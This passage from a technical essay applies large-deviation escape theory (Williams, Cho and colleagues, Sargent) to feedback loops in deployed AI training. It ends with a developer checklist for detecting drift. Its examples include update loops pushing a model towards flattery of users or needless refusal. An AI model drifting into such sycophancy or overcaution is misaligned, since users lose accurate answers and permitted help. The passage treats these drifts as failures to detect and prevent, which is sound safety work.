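and it again has a root at zero and a negative one. The negative root has no simple formula, but a computer finds it easily. It is about −0.66 at x = 0.325 and −1.48 at x = 0.25, and the area between the root and zero, from 0.25 to 0.4, is about 0.103.

The root also gives the probability that users appear to accept with during an escape. At each point on the route, they behave as though their acceptance probability were 0.4eᵃ/(0.6 + 0.4eᵃ). This probability starts at 40%, falls to about 26% when the estimate is halfway to the threshold, and ends at about 13%. Rejections have to become more frequent because the average update pulls the estimate back harder as it moves away from its starting point.

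The Gaussian answer is too low because it makes very poor runs look more likely than they are. It even allows acceptance rates below zero. The error in S is only about a tenth, but dividing by a small ε magnifies it:

| Gain ε | exp(S/ε), Gaussian | exp(S/ε), exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 110 | 170 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 30,000 |

S is also very sensitive to the distance from the threshold. If users accepted the suggestion 30% of the time, it would still be worth showing, but the Gaussian cost would drop to 0.05²/0.21, or about 0.012. At a gain of 0.01, exp(S/ε) would be about 3 instead of 12,000. A learner like this would stop showing marginally useful suggestions long before it stopped showing good ones.

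These costs hold only if users respond independently. When consecutive data are correlated, Williams replaces H with a long-run version that accounts for the dependence between updates. Suppose each response has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically. The long-run variance is then three times as large, and the Gaussian cost falls to a third. At a gain of 0.01, exp(S/ε) drops from 12,000 to about 23. Estimating S from the variance of single updates would give a value three times too high in this example.

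### What the theorem establishes

Williams's Theorem 4.1 connects S to probabilities and waiting times. The learner starts at a stable rest point inside a region G, and the time horizon T̄ is fixed. The exit time τ equals ε times the number of updates before the learner first leaves G.

If the shocks are bounded and S does not jump when the edge of the region shifts slightly, then as ε shrinks

$$\varepsilon \log P(\text{exit before } \bar T) \to -S$$

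In other words, the probability of an escape within the horizon behaves like exp(−S/ε). Under the same conditions, the exit time lies between exp((S − δ)/ε) and exp((S + δ)/ε) with a probability that approaches one, however small δ is, and the mean exit time obeys

$$\varepsilon \log \mathbb{E}[\tau] \to S$$

The theorem also shows that if the learner escapes within the horizon, it almost certainly stays close to the minimum-cost path during its final departure and leaves G near the end of that path. This does not apply to earlier excursions that turned back.

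For unbounded shocks with sufficiently thin tails, such as Gaussian ones, Williams proves only that the escape probability is at most of the order of exp(−S/ε). The results on exit times and routes do not extend to this case. The difference may be minor in practice, since Williams reports that the earlier study of the inflation model found nearly identical results with bounded and unbounded shocks. The full theorem applies to the suggestion learner because acceptances and rejections are bounded.

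A shorter time horizon slightly raises the cost of escape. In the Gaussian version of the example, the cost is 0.108 for an escape within one unit of time (50 updates at a gain of 0.02) and 0.094 for an escape within three units. Allowing more time barely lowers it further. For mean exit times, the relevant cost is the one with no time limit.

Most of the underlying mathematics comes from Freidlin and Wentzell's work of around 1970 and from a 1989 paper by Dupuis and Kushner, whose general result Williams found difficult to apply. Williams contributed an explicit formula for H in models where an agent learns a linear relationship and the shocks are Gaussian, including models in which the economy has its own dynamics. Analyzing an update loop also requires a theory in which the data distribution depends on the learner's current state. Hult and colleagues credit Dupuis with the most general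 result of this kind for constant gains.

Earlier proofs for shrinking gains assumed that the distribution of the data did not depend on the learner's state. Hult and colleagues removed that assumption in 2025. Their theorem covers many step-size schedules, including the 1/n of a learner that averages all its data, but they leave constant gains to future work. With a gain of 1/n, the number of updates in one unit of time grows in proportion to n, and so does the exponent in the escape probability. The chances of escape in successive periods therefore shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and a learner that never discards data may never escape.

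### Growth without a level

The table above doesn't give waiting times. The theorem fixes how fast the waiting time grows as ε shrinks, but an unknown factor remains in front:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx S_0 + \frac{S}{\varepsilon}$$

The theorem gives no value for S₀ because multiplying both sides by ε and letting ε go to zero removes this factor, whether it is 2 or 2,000. The same limit removes a factor of 1/ε, so the result is the same whether time is counted in updates or in units of 1/ε updates.

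Reading exp(S/ε) as a number of updates can be misleading. For the suggestion learner at a gain of 0.1, its value is 2.8, but the estimate needs at least five updates to fall from 0.4 to below 0.25, even if every suggestion is rejected. Comparing values at different gains is more informative. Lowering the gain from 0.02 to 0.01 should make the wait roughly 170 times as long, with a modest correction from the factor that exp(S/ε) leaves out.

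The theorem's bounds on the exit time are also imprecise. With δ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 7 times the lower one at ε = 0.01, and almost 500 million times the lower one at ε = 0.001. The bounds are close only in the exponent. Finding the actual size of the exit time requires simulating the learner or deriving the missing factor separately, as physicists have done for simple systems since Kramers in 1940. There are also results for a fixed gain. For example, *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives a Gaussian approximation with an error bound that holds without taking a limit. However, a Gaussian approximation is most useful for ordinary fluctuations, and the table shows how inaccurate it can be for rare ones.

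### After the exit

The theorem covers the learner only until it leaves the region. After that, its behavior depends on the average update outside the region. In the inflation and monopoly models, the average update eventually brings beliefs back, so escapes recur. The suggestion learner stops collecting data once its estimate falls below 0.25, so it has no average update there to bring the estimate back. The estimate might stay at 0.248 forever while the true rate is 0.4, and under Cursor's simplified reward the learner would forgo an average reward of 0.15 for every suggestion it withholds.

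The learner will also fall into this trap eventually. At a gain of 0.02, 69 rejections in a row bring any estimate below 0.25, even one that starts at 1. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any given month, but its probability never falls to zero, so over unlimited time the learner stops showing the suggestion with probability one. A smaller gain only delays this. If escapes were temporary, the long-run question would be what share of its time the learner spends away from the rest point, but because this trap is permanent, the question is whether the learner falls into it while the product is still in use.

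### Finding the route in several dimensions

With two or more dimensions, the condition H = 0 no longer determines a, so a computer has to search for the route. Williams uses a method called "shooting", in which a program picks a starting value for a, follows Hamilton's equations until the path reaches the edge of the region, and records the cost. It assigns an arbitrarily large cost to paths that don't escape. The program then adjusts the starting value until the cost stops falling. This works for a monopolist with two beliefs, but it becomes delicate in larger systems because a tiny change in the starting value can produce a completely different path.

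Another approach computes the cost of reaching every point on a grid. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six, so the approach is practical only for systems with few dimensions. *Most probable escape paths in periodically driven nonlinear oscillators* (2022) describes a similar limit for a graphical method that works for a single oscillator. For linked arrays of oscillators, the paper replaces the graph with a numerical search over the path's starting conditions.

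The minimum action method avoids both problems by treating the whole path as the unknown. It represents the route as a chain of points from the rest point to the destination, computes the total cost, and repeatedly shifts the points to lower it, much as training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss. The lowest-cost path takes infinitely long to leave a rest point, since its speed there is zero. The geometric version of the method, which Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden describe in a simplified form, therefore spaces the points by distance along the path instead of by time, so a finite chain can represent the whole route.

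The problem is much easier if the average update always points straight downhill on some fixed loss f and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. The most likely escape route then climbs a path that the average updates would follow down. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, derive costs for this case that depend only on differences in loss. A climb of Δf has cost 2Δf/σ², so one only has to find the lowest pass out of the valley. In the Gaussian version of the suggestion learner, the loss (x − 0.4)²/2 rises by 0.01125 on the way to the threshold, and the formula again gives a cost of 0.094.

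A learner that shapes its own data generally has no such fixed loss, because moving x changes the data and so changes the loss. *An Improved Adaptive Minimum Action Method for the Calculation of Transition Path* (2017) explains that the shortcuts no longer hold in systems of this type. The escape route can differ from the route back, so one has to search for the escape route directly.

### Why this fails for billions of weights

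The theory itself holds in any number of dimensions. Azizian and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size on a broad class of losses with many valleys. They proved that the share of time training spends near each valley or other flat point in the long run depends exponentially on an "energy" divided by the step size. The energy reflects the noise as well as the loss, so the most visited valley need not be the deepest. A sequel, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025), gives matching upper and lower bounds on the time training needs to reach the lowest valley. Both bounds depend mainly on the hardest obstacles along the way.

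These results assume that the loss function stays the same whatever state the learner is in, and the 2024 paper also requires some noise at every state. An update loop can violate both conditions. The suggestion learner, for instance, receives no data below its threshold.

The larger obstacle is computing H. Even in the Gaussian approximation, H depends on how the noise in each weight correlates with the noise in every other weight, and a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ such pairs. The exact formula doesn't require computing these correlations, but it averages an exponential over the gradients of all the training examples, and the search must compute this average at every point on every trial path. Engineers could approximate the average by sampling examples, but its largest terms often come from the rarest examples, which a sample is likely to miss.

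Faster computers would not be enough to compute the escape route for an update loop. The calculation uses H(x, a), which describes the data that users would produce if they were using the model at x. Along an escape route, x passes through models that nobody has deployed, and the most important are those that have begun to misbehave. Yan's review describes neural networks that help search for routes in large systems, but these methods start from a known formula for the average update and the noise, and no comparable formula exists for users' reactions to a chatbot.

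An incomplete search also makes the system look safer than it is. Every path out of the region costs at least S, so a program that stops at a path costing more than S overestimates both S and the waiting time. At a gain of 0.01, overestimating the suggestion learner's cost by 0.02 would make its wait look about seven times as long as it is.

### Working with a few behavioural measures

The remaining option is to compute the escape route in terms of the summary numbers from the previous section, such as the refusal rate or how often the model agrees with users' mistakes. With three or four of these numbers, any of the methods above runs on an ordinary computer.

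Large-deviation theory handles this kind of reduction with the contraction principle. Under this principle, the cost of reaching a given refusal rate is the lowest cost among all settings of the weights that produce that rate. The principle guarantees that a cost exists for the refusal rate alone, but calculating it this way requires the costs for the full system, which are infeasible to compute. In practice one would have to fit a small model directly to the history of the measures, as if they were the learner's entire state, and the principle doesn't justify doing so.

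A two-variable example shows what can go wrong. Let x be the refusal rate's distance from normal, and let h be a trait that nobody tracks, such as a tendency to read ambiguous requests as harmful. Both return to zero on average, but h also pushes the refusal rate up:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + h, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -h$$

At each update, x and h receive independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose an analyst measures the pull on x by shifting only the refusal rate, and estimates the noise from how much that rate jumps between updates. The analyst would calculate that reaching a distance d costs d²/σ². The true cost is a third lower, because on the most likely route h builds up first and then carries x along. If the analyst's value of exp(S/ε) were 8,100, the correct value would be about 400.

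In this example, the analyst could have found the right cost by fitting the model to a long record of the refusal rate, because the recorded swings already include the effect of h. This works only because the equations are linear. A deployed model's history mostly covers its ordinary fluctuations, and the route to the edge of the region lies largely outside them, so the fitted model has to extrapolate. In Williams's monopoly model, the cost rises near the rest point and then stays almost flat over a long distance, so extrapolating from the early rise would greatly overstate the cost.

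A reduced model also omits any escape route through behaviour that nobody measures. If an assistant's most likely failure were a slow change in how it handles medical questions, a calculation based only on refusals and agreement could correctly return a large S for those two behaviours and miss that failure.

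## Checking whether the loop can push itself away from intended behaviour

Computing an escape route for a deployed model is infeasible, but a developer can check any update loop for whether the average update returns the learner to its rest point or pushes it further away after chance has moved it slightly. If the average update always returns it, the learner only fluctuates around that point, and a large departure requires unlucky updates the whole way. If the average update starts pushing the learner away after a short distance, unlucky updates only have to carry it that far. The learner then makes large excursions, which tend to look alike.

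Lowering the gain affects wobbles and excursions differently. Williams compares the monopoly model with a model of investors who learn to forecast asset prices from dividends. The investors' forecasts affect the prices they learn from, but their model of prices has the right form. As the gain falls, their booms and crashes become smaller and rarer, while the monopolist's price jumps become rarer but do not shrink. So feedback between a learner and its data is not enough to produce large, regular excursions.

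### How steady inflation hides the truth

The inflation model shows where the extra push can come from. In its simplest version, the government picks a target for inflation, π\*, and misses it by a random amount. The public knows the target and expects it. Inflation π and unemployment U are then

$$\pi = \pi^* + 0.3\,w_2, \qquad U = 5 - (\pi - \pi^*) + 0.3\,w_1$$

where w₁ and w₂ are independent shocks with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point, but only if the public didn't expect it. Raising the target achieves nothing, and average unemployment is 5% at any target.

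The government doesn't know this. It fits a straight line, U = α + βπ, to its data and treats the slope β as a lasting trade-off. It dislikes inflation and unemployment equally, so it minimises the expected value of U² + π², which gives the target

$$\pi^* = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

The only rest point is β = −1 and α = 10, where the target is 5%. The slope fits the data because, while the target is constant, all variation in inflation is unexpected, and unexpected inflation lowers unemployment one for one. But the government also concludes from its line that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment, when unemployment would actually stay at 5%. It could discover this by varying the target, but it has no reason to try, given its beliefs. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap.

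A run of chance shocks can start an escape from the trap. Suppose that for a while w₁ and w₂ have the same sign and size. Whenever inflation comes in 0.3 above the target, the surprise lowers unemployment by 0.3, but the other shock raises it by 0.3. Unemployment stays at 5% while inflation varies, so the trade-off between them looks flatter than it is. The government then sees less benefit in inflation and lowers its target.

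The lower target then produces new evidence for a flatter slope. Suppose the government's beliefs have reached β = −0.8 and α = 9. It now aims for inflation of about 4.4% and expects unemployment of 5.5%, but unemployment still averages 5%. Its records contain an old cluster of observations around 5% inflation and a new cluster around 4.4%, with the same average unemployment in both. A line through the two clusters is flat, so the government's estimate flattens again. It cuts inflation again, and the new observations land even further from the old ones.

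The process stops when the estimated slope and the inflation target are both close to zero. At that point the government's forecasts are right on average, and the only variation left in inflation comes from small misses around the new target. These misses again show unexpected inflation lowering unemployment one for one. As the old cluster fades from its estimates, the government rediscovers the trade-off and slowly raises inflation back to 5%.

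### The estimate that lags behind

The government remembers the old cluster through a second running estimate, which it needs for its least-squares fit. Writing φ = (π, 1) for the inputs to the line and x = (β, α) for the government's beliefs, the learning rule is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \varepsilon R_n^{-1}\varphi_n\,(U_n - \alpha_n - \beta_n\pi_n), \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n + \varepsilon\,(\varphi_n\varphi_n^{\top} - R_n)$$

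The matrix R records the recent level and spread of inflation. Because the rule divides by R, a forecast error moves the slope a long way if inflation has barely varied. At the rest point, R corresponds to a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, and the change in the slope simplifies to

$$\Delta\beta = \varepsilon\,\frac{(\pi - 5)(U - \alpha - \beta\pi)}{0.09}$$

With the same beliefs as before, β = −0.8 and α = 9, inflation is about 0.6 below 5 and unemployment is about 0.5 below the forecast. Both deviations are negative, so their product is positive, and it averages about 0.28 over the shocks. Dividing by 0.09 gives a rate of change in the slope of +3.1 per unit of time, away from −1. With the same beliefs and new data, but with R already adjusted to the new target, the average update would move the slope back towards −1 at a rate of −0.2.

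For a small, sudden displacement d of the slope, with the intercept adjusting so that the line still passes through the old cluster, a short calculation gives an average rate of change of roughly

$$-d + 69\,d^2$$

The first term pulls the slope back towards −1. The second term comes from the change in policy and is positive whether d is positive or negative, so it pushes a flatter slope further from −1 but helps return a steeper one. Once the slope has jumped from −1 to about −0.986, the second term is larger than the first.

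The eigenvalue test measures only the response to infinitesimal displacements, so it misses the second term. Cho and colleagues' rest point passes the test comfortably, with eigenvalues of −1 and −0.5. But at a gain of 0.02, the slope's ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, far more than the push needed for an escape, so escapes are frequent at such gains.

A QuantEcon lecture on Cho and colleagues isolates the effect by switching off the shocks. It sets the government's initial beliefs to β = −0.6 and α = 7, which imply inflation of 3.1%, and then follows the average update. If R still has its old value, inflation falls further, to 1.7%, before it climbs back to 5%. If R starts at the value that matches the new beliefs, inflation rises towards 5% from the beginning.

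Because the rule divides by the variance of past inflation, a government that controls inflation more precisely moves along the escape route faster. The lecture forces an escape by giving the government shocks that flatten the trade-off. Reducing the size of the government's misses from 0.45 to 0.2 cuts the time to reach the edge of the region from 0.740 to 0.171. These times measure how fast an escape proceeds once it is under way and don't by themselves show how often escapes begin.

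### A race between four patterns of shocks

Random shocks can push the government's beliefs in other directions too, but Cho and colleagues explain why its escapes lead to low inflation. They use a version of the model in which each of two shocks is either +1 or −1, giving four equally likely combinations per period. They show that the most efficient way out uses only two combinations whose effects point the same way, and that there are four such pairs. The probability of staying within one pair halves with each update, so the most likely exit is through the pair that reaches the edge in the fewest updates.

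The QuantEcon lecture runs this race to a circle of radius 5 around the rest point, in slope and intercept coordinates. It then repeats the race with R adjusting instantly. Times are in units of 1/ε updates, so a time of 0.344 is about 17 updates at a gain of ε = 0.02.

| Shock pattern | What the data seem to show | Exit time | Inflation at exit | Exit time without the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
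| w₁ = w₂ | Inflation has no effect on unemployment | 0.344 | 0.12 | 3.941 |
| w₁ = −w₂ | Inflation has twice its true short-run effect | 8.633 | 6.97 | 1.194 |
| w₁ = +1 | Unemployment is 0.3 higher than normal | never | – | never |
| w₁ = −1 | Unemployment is 0.3 lower than normal | 0.473 | 0.22 | never |

At the start, shocks that flatten the trade-off and shocks that steepen it move the government's beliefs at the same speed in opposite directions, so nothing yet favours low inflation. The effects then diverge because the average update soon reinforces the flattening and counteracts the steepening.

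Persistently low unemployment also leads to an escape, although it isn't direct evidence about the trade-off. It lowers the intercept, which leads the government to cut inflation slightly. Inflation would settle at 4.7% without the lag, but with it, the small cut is enough to set off the same reinforcement, and inflation falls almost to zero.

When R adjusts instantly, the steepening pattern dominates and the government escapes towards higher inflation, exiting at about 6.5%. The lag in R therefore determines both the speed and the direction of escape. Anyone who modelled the government's beliefs but left out R would predict an escape in the wrong direction.

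The race identifies the exit point but is a poor guide to timing. An unbroken run of favourable shocks is an unlikely way to escape, as it was for the learner tracking code suggestions. Real escapes also include many ordinary shocks, so they take longer. Cho and colleagues found that the winning pattern reached the edge sooner than the fastest of 1,000 simulated escapes.

### Why the monopolist's price jumps

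Williams's monopoly model shows that excursions depend on what the learner has got wrong. The firm aims for a price p\*, a cost shock moves the actual price p, and the quantity sold is

$$q = 10 - p + 0.2\,w_1 + 0.2\,\rho\,w_2, \qquad p = p^* + 0.2\,w_2$$

The parameter ρ links cost shocks to demand shocks. Williams calls it a correlation, but at ρ = −1 the ordinary correlation between the two is about −0.7, because demand also has a shock of its own. Average costs are zero, so the most profitable price is 5.

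With ρ = −1, a cost shock that raises the price by 0.2 also lowers demand by 0.2. Sales fall by 0.4, and the firm attributes the whole drop to the price. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the model a learner fits and the process that generates its data. The firm estimates a slope of −2 instead of the true −1, charges 3.33, and earns an expected profit of 22.2 when it could earn 25.

To see why this rest point produces excursions, flatten the firm's estimated slope by 0.2 and work out the average update:

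| | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the rest point | −2 | −1 |
| Slope after the push | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| New price | 3.52 | 5.63 |
| Sales the firm expects | 6.33 | 4.50 |
| Average sales | 6.48 | 4.38 |
| Average rate of change of the slope | +0.49 | −2.2 |

In both cases the firm raises its price because customers seem less sensitive than before. A deliberate price rise isn't tied to any cost shock, so it reveals how customers really respond. With ρ = −1, they are even less sensitive than the firm now thinks, and it raises the price again. With ρ = 0, the firm's original estimate was right, and the price rise shows that the lucky run had made the estimate less accurate.

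When ρ = −1, the firm's forecasts are right on average once the price reaches about 5, and the firm stops raising it. Only the accidental price movements remain, and these still coincide with demand shocks, so the firm gradually relearns its mistake.

The simulations fit this account. With ρ = −1, small departures went in both directions, but at a gain of 0.01 nearly all the large ones led to a flatter slope and a higher price. With ρ = 0, large escapes never appeared, even in the longest runs. In this model the firm's counterpart to R is a constant, fixed at its rest-point value. Reinforcement can therefore occur when an estimate is never updated, as well as when it adjusts slowly.

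Williams notes that the other known models with one equilibrium and prominent escapes also involve a misspecified learner. In one, two competing firms each ignore the other's behaviour, and their escapes resemble price wars. This pattern comes from a handful of models and is not a theorem.

### What makes excursions more or less likely

Two learners can behave identically at the rest point but differ in how easily they leave it. In a fuller version of the inflation model, the government's equation also includes the last two values of inflation and of unemployment. The coefficients on these four terms are all zero at the rest point, so the government sets the same 5% inflation as in the simple version. It still escapes sooner: in the QuantEcon lecture on Cho and colleagues, the median first escape at a gain of 0.002 comes after 200 periods, compared with 948 for the simple version.

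The extra coefficients make it easier for the government to change its mind. It can conclude that lasting inflation has no benefit while still believing that inflation lowers unemployment in the short run, and a less unusual run of shocks is enough to lead it there. Cho and colleagues calculated an escape cost about fifty times lower for the fuller model, but that figure depends on the faulty shortcut that Williams later corrected, so the simulated times are better evidence. The result doesn't show that larger models always escape more easily, because these particular coefficients happened to create a new escape path.

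The learner's assumptions about change also matter. In *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, Sargent and Williams give the government a Kalman filter, a learning rule that starts from an explicit assumption, or prior, about how much each coefficient drifts over time. They vary this prior while keeping the economy the same. Constant-gain least squares corresponds closely to one particular prior.

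The seemingly cautious assumption that the slope drifts less makes the rest point unstable over a middle range. Inflation then cycles between roughly 5% and roughly zero without any unusual shocks, through steady drift rather than a series of escapes.

Assuming that the intercept drifts less has the opposite effect. At a gain of 0.05, the mean time to escape rises from 22.9 periods to 167.3, and at 0.03 it rises from 39.3 to 803.1. (QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* states in passing that this prior speeds escapes up, which contradicts the paper's simulations.)

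A third change, weakening the assumed link between drift in the slope and drift in the intercept, makes escapes faster at a high gain and slower at a low one. At a gain of 0.05, the government escapes after 5.8 periods on average, a quarter of the time it takes with the original prior. At 0.015, it takes 936.6 periods, about ten times the original 92. A developer who compared two training methods at a high gain could therefore pick the one that is less stable at the lower gain used in deployment.

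Sargent and Williams also explain why inflation in Sims's simulation didn't return to the rest point after its escape. The simulated government assumed that the random variation in unemployment had a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true value was 0.5, so it treated noise as information about the economy. Correcting the assumption brought inflation back to the rest point, and so did cutting the gain to a fifth of its value, which is an equivalent change in this model.

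*Escaping Nash and volatile inflation* (Ellison and Yates, 2007) adds a shock to unemployment that the government can see and offset but that the public can't anticipate when it sets prices. The government varies inflation to counter it. At a gain of 0.01, making this shock three times as large as the others raises the mean time to a first escape from 170 periods to 1,891. At a gain of 0.0025, the mean rises from 1,088 to 228,256.

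Offsetting the shock creates more unexpected inflation, which lowers unemployment, so the government collects more evidence for a slope of −1. The variance of inflation at the rest point roughly triples, which weakens the amplification, and a misleading run of shocks now has to mask the effects of the government's own reactions as well as its errors in controlling inflation. Ellison and Yates also found that the 2002 escape path for the simple model was only a local minimum of the action, which measures how unlikely a path is. The most likely path they found has an action about a tenth lower.

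More varied data made the government's behaviour more stable here, but it also entrenched the government's mistaken belief in a trade-off, because all the added variation was unexpected, and unexpected variation supports that belief. Announced changes in the target would have shown that belief to be false. Collecting more varied data can therefore help or hurt a developer who wants to keep a model at its intended behaviour, depending on what the data show about the alternatives.

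### A checklist for an update loop

These studies all use simple learners with one to six coefficients, not language models, so applying their results to a language model is an inference. The following questions can identify a loop that deserves closer study, but they can't show that a loop is safe.

1. What data does the current behaviour suppress? For each behaviour that matters, count how many interactions since the last update contain a real alternative. An assistant that almost always agrees with its users will produce few ratings of disagreement, much as the government produces no data on a 3% target. A low count doesn't show that the model will escape, but it does mean that a small change in behaviour could produce data unlike anything in the recent training set.

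2. Do accidental and deliberate changes in behaviour have the same effect? Suppose a model writes long answers mainly to hard questions, and users rate those answers lower because the questions are hard. Training may then penalise length, just as the monopolist blames its price for a fall in demand. If a chance run of good ratings made answers longer across the board, the new data could show that length does no harm, and the average update would favour still longer answers. Developers can check for this by randomly varying the length of a small share of answers and comparing the effect on ratings with the pattern in ordinary logs. A large gap between the two points to a direction in which the loop might run.

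3. What does the loop do after a small push? A developer could fine-tune a copy of the current checkpoint to flatter slightly more, show it to a small random group of users, and compute the update that their data would produce, without releasing the result. The useful measurement is whether this update, averaged over many batches, reduces the flattery or increases it. The test needs several sizes of push and both directions. In the inflation model, a sudden push of 0.01 towards a flatter slope dies out, while a push of 0.2 grows, and a push of 0.2 the other way dies out too. If the smallest push that grows is no larger than the behaviour's usual variation between updates, large excursions are likely to be common.

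4. What would the data from a changed model reward? Users may rate flattering answers highly, in which case a few more of them would bring in more ratings in favour of flattery. Collecting additional ratings of the same kind would then strengthen the push. The developer would need to change what the reward measures, for instance by checking answers for accuracy separately from users' approval.

5. Which running estimates lag behind the model? The training algorithm usually keeps some. Adam, a widely used one, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust the weight. After a long quiet period this average is small, so an unusual batch can cause outsized steps until the average catches up, which takes from about twenty to about a thousand steps depending on the setting. This only partly resembles the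 government's R, because Adam keeps a separate average for each weight and ignores how they vary together. Running averages used to rescale rewards can lag in a similar way. So can a reward model, a network trained on past ratings to score new replies. If its ratings all come from older checkpoints, it may misjudge behaviour that those checkpoints rarely showed, and if nobody retrains it, it never catches up.

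6. Does the push test include those lagging estimates? A copy with a freshly reset optimiser could return to normal when the production system would not. In the inflation model, bringing R up to date changes both the direction and the speed of the escape. The test should therefore start from the production system's saved running averages and use the same reward model. If production resets its optimiser at every update, the test should do the same.

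7. What has changed since the last test? The inflation model's behaviour at rest was the same with two coefficients or six, and the same under several priors, but its escapes were very different. A new base model, reward, optimiser setting or gain is a reason to repeat the push test, even if the new checkpoint gives the same answers as the old one on every standard evaluation.

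## Estimating how often simple learners escape

The push test can show that a loop amplifies small departures from its rest point, but not whether an escape will come next month or in a thousand years. In the inflation model, the formula exp(S/ε) is almost no help in estimating that time at the gains economists normally use, even though S can be computed for a simple learner.

### Exit times in the inflation model

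The QuantEcon lecture on Cho and colleagues simulates 400 governments for each of several gains. Each government starts at the rest point, and the lecture counts the periods until its beliefs leave the circle of radius 5. The escape cost for this circle is about 0.0005.

| Gain ε | Mean exit time (periods) | Median | ε × mean | exp(S/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.8 | 11 | 1.58 | 1.005 |
| 0.05 | 27.6 | 22 | 1.38 | 1.010 |
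| 0.03 | 46.1 | 36 | 1.38 | 1.017 |
| 0.02 | 77.1 | 59 | 1.54 | 1.025 |
| 0.01 | 173.6 | 135 | 1.74 | 1.051 |
| 0.005 | 405.5 | 329 | 2.03 | 1.105 |

Every government in the table escaped towards low inflation, after roughly one and a half to two memory lengths whatever the gain. The learner's memory is about 1/ε updates long, so halving the gain about doubles the escape time, as it does for steady drift. The increase in escape time from 16 periods to 406 comes almost entirely from this longer memory, because the exponential factor never exceeds 1.11.

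Escapes are so common at these gains that the rest point poorly describes what the government usually does. Over 20,000 periods at a gain of 0.02, its inflation target is above 4% only a tenth of the time and averages 2.5%, half the rest-point value. Beliefs seldom return fully to the rest point before the next escape begins, so the mean time to a first exit is not the mean interval between later ones.

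Escapes become rare only at far smaller gains. In a second set of simulations, the mean exit time is 1,114 periods at a gain of 0.0025 and 4,629 at 0.001. Even at 0.001, exp(S/ε) is only about 1.6, but it reaches 12 at a gain of 0.0002.

### The dispute over plausible gains

Kolyuzhnov, Bogomolova and Slobodyan (2006), in *Escape Dynamics*, argued that large-deviation theory is the wrong tool for this model at economically plausible gains (0.001 to 0.01, by their estimate). The theory assumes that the learner stays near each point long enough for the noise to average out. In the version with lags, they found that the random part of an update near the rest point is typically hundreds or thousands of times as large as the average update. The pull back to the rest point would become visible only after hundreds or thousands of updates, and by then the government has usually left the area.

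They therefore dropped the pull altogether and treated the government's beliefs as a random walk in the direction where the noise is strongest. If r is the distance to the edge of the region and λ the variance of the noise in that direction, the mean exit time is

$$\text{mean number of updates} \approx \frac{r^2}{\lambda\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula is easy to check in the simple version of the model. At the rest point, each update changes the slope by ε·w₁·w₂, which has a standard deviation of ε. A random walk with steps that size takes (d/ε)² steps on average to move a distance d in either direction. Kolyuzhnov and colleagues used a small region whose edge is 0.025 from the rest point in slope, roughly where the average update stops moving beliefs straight back toward that point. At a gain of 0.001, the random walk takes (0.025/0.001)² = 625 updates on average to reach the edge, and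 their formula gives 627.

| Gain ε | Random-walk formula | Simulated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| 0.001 | 627 | 734 |
| 0.0004 | 3,919 | 4,928 |
| 0.00005 | 251,000 | 1,980,000 |
| 0.00003 | 697,000 | 43,800,000 |

These times aren't comparable with the QuantEcon ones, because leaving this small region is much easier than leaving the circle of radius 5. Leaving it also isn't yet an escape to low inflation, because a random walk leaves on the side of a steeper slope about half the time, and from there the average update brings beliefs back.

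The formula works well around a gain of 0.001. At 0.01, it underestimates the wait by nearly half, because the learner escapes in only a handful of updates and the random-walk approximation needs many small steps. At 0.00003, it underestimates the wait by a factor of 63, because the learner stays near the rest point long enough for the pull back toward it to matter, and the wait has begun to grow exponentially as the gain shrinks.

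In the version with lags, the random-walk formula is still within 15% of the simulations at a gain of 0.00002, where the mean exit time is 110,000 periods. If a period is a quarter of a year, a government with that gain would wait, on average, twenty thousand years or longer for an episode of low inflation. Large-deviation theory therefore starts to fit this model only at gains so low that escapes are too rare to explain any real one. The journal version, *Escape dynamics* (2014), also finds that the theory fits poorly at gains where escapes are not rare, and reports a relatively good fit at the lowest gains.

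Williams replied that the theory does describe escapes at plausible gains in two other models, the monopolist with correlated shocks and the investors who forecast asset prices from dividends. For the investors, an escape is a move of 1.5 in their estimated response of prices to dividends. In both models, the logarithm of the mean exit time rises with 1/ε at close to the predicted rate once the gain is small. At larger gains, the investors escape sooner than the theory predicts. Williams chose the height of the predicted line for the investors to fit the simulations, so the fit tests how fast their mean exit time grows as the gain shrinks, but not how long it is at a given gain.

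The findings are compatible because the models have very different escape costs. Williams plots the monopolist's escape costs on a scale that runs to 0.04. With a cost S of 0.01 and a gain ε of 1/300, for example, S/ε is 3 and the exponential factor is about 20. At the same gain, the inflation model's cost of 0.0005 gives a factor of 1.16. As a rough guide, the exponential formula becomes useful when S/ε is well above 1. At lower values, the wait depends mostly on how fast noise moves the learner and how long the escape route takes to travel.

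Sargent and Williams compare two priors in the inflation model. With the standard prior, the government's escape cost S is about 0.0003. Tightening the prior on the intercept raises S to 0.28, so at a gain of 0.03, S/ε rises from about 0.01 to more than 9. The same change lengthened the mean wait from 39 periods to 803. Whether a gain counts as small therefore depends on both the learning rule and the economy.

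### Large excursions from ordinary shocks

We can misjudge the size of excursions as well as their frequency. In the Gaussian examples so far, the probability of an excursion falls exponentially with the square of its distance, so very large ones are almost impossible. Benhabib and Dave (2011), in *Learning, Large Deviations and Rare Events*, prove that a constant-gain learner can produce much larger excursions than those in the Gaussian examples, even when every shock is bounded.

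They study investors much like Williams's, whose belief x about how prices respond to dividends follows

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda_{n+1}\,x_n + \psi_{n+1}$$

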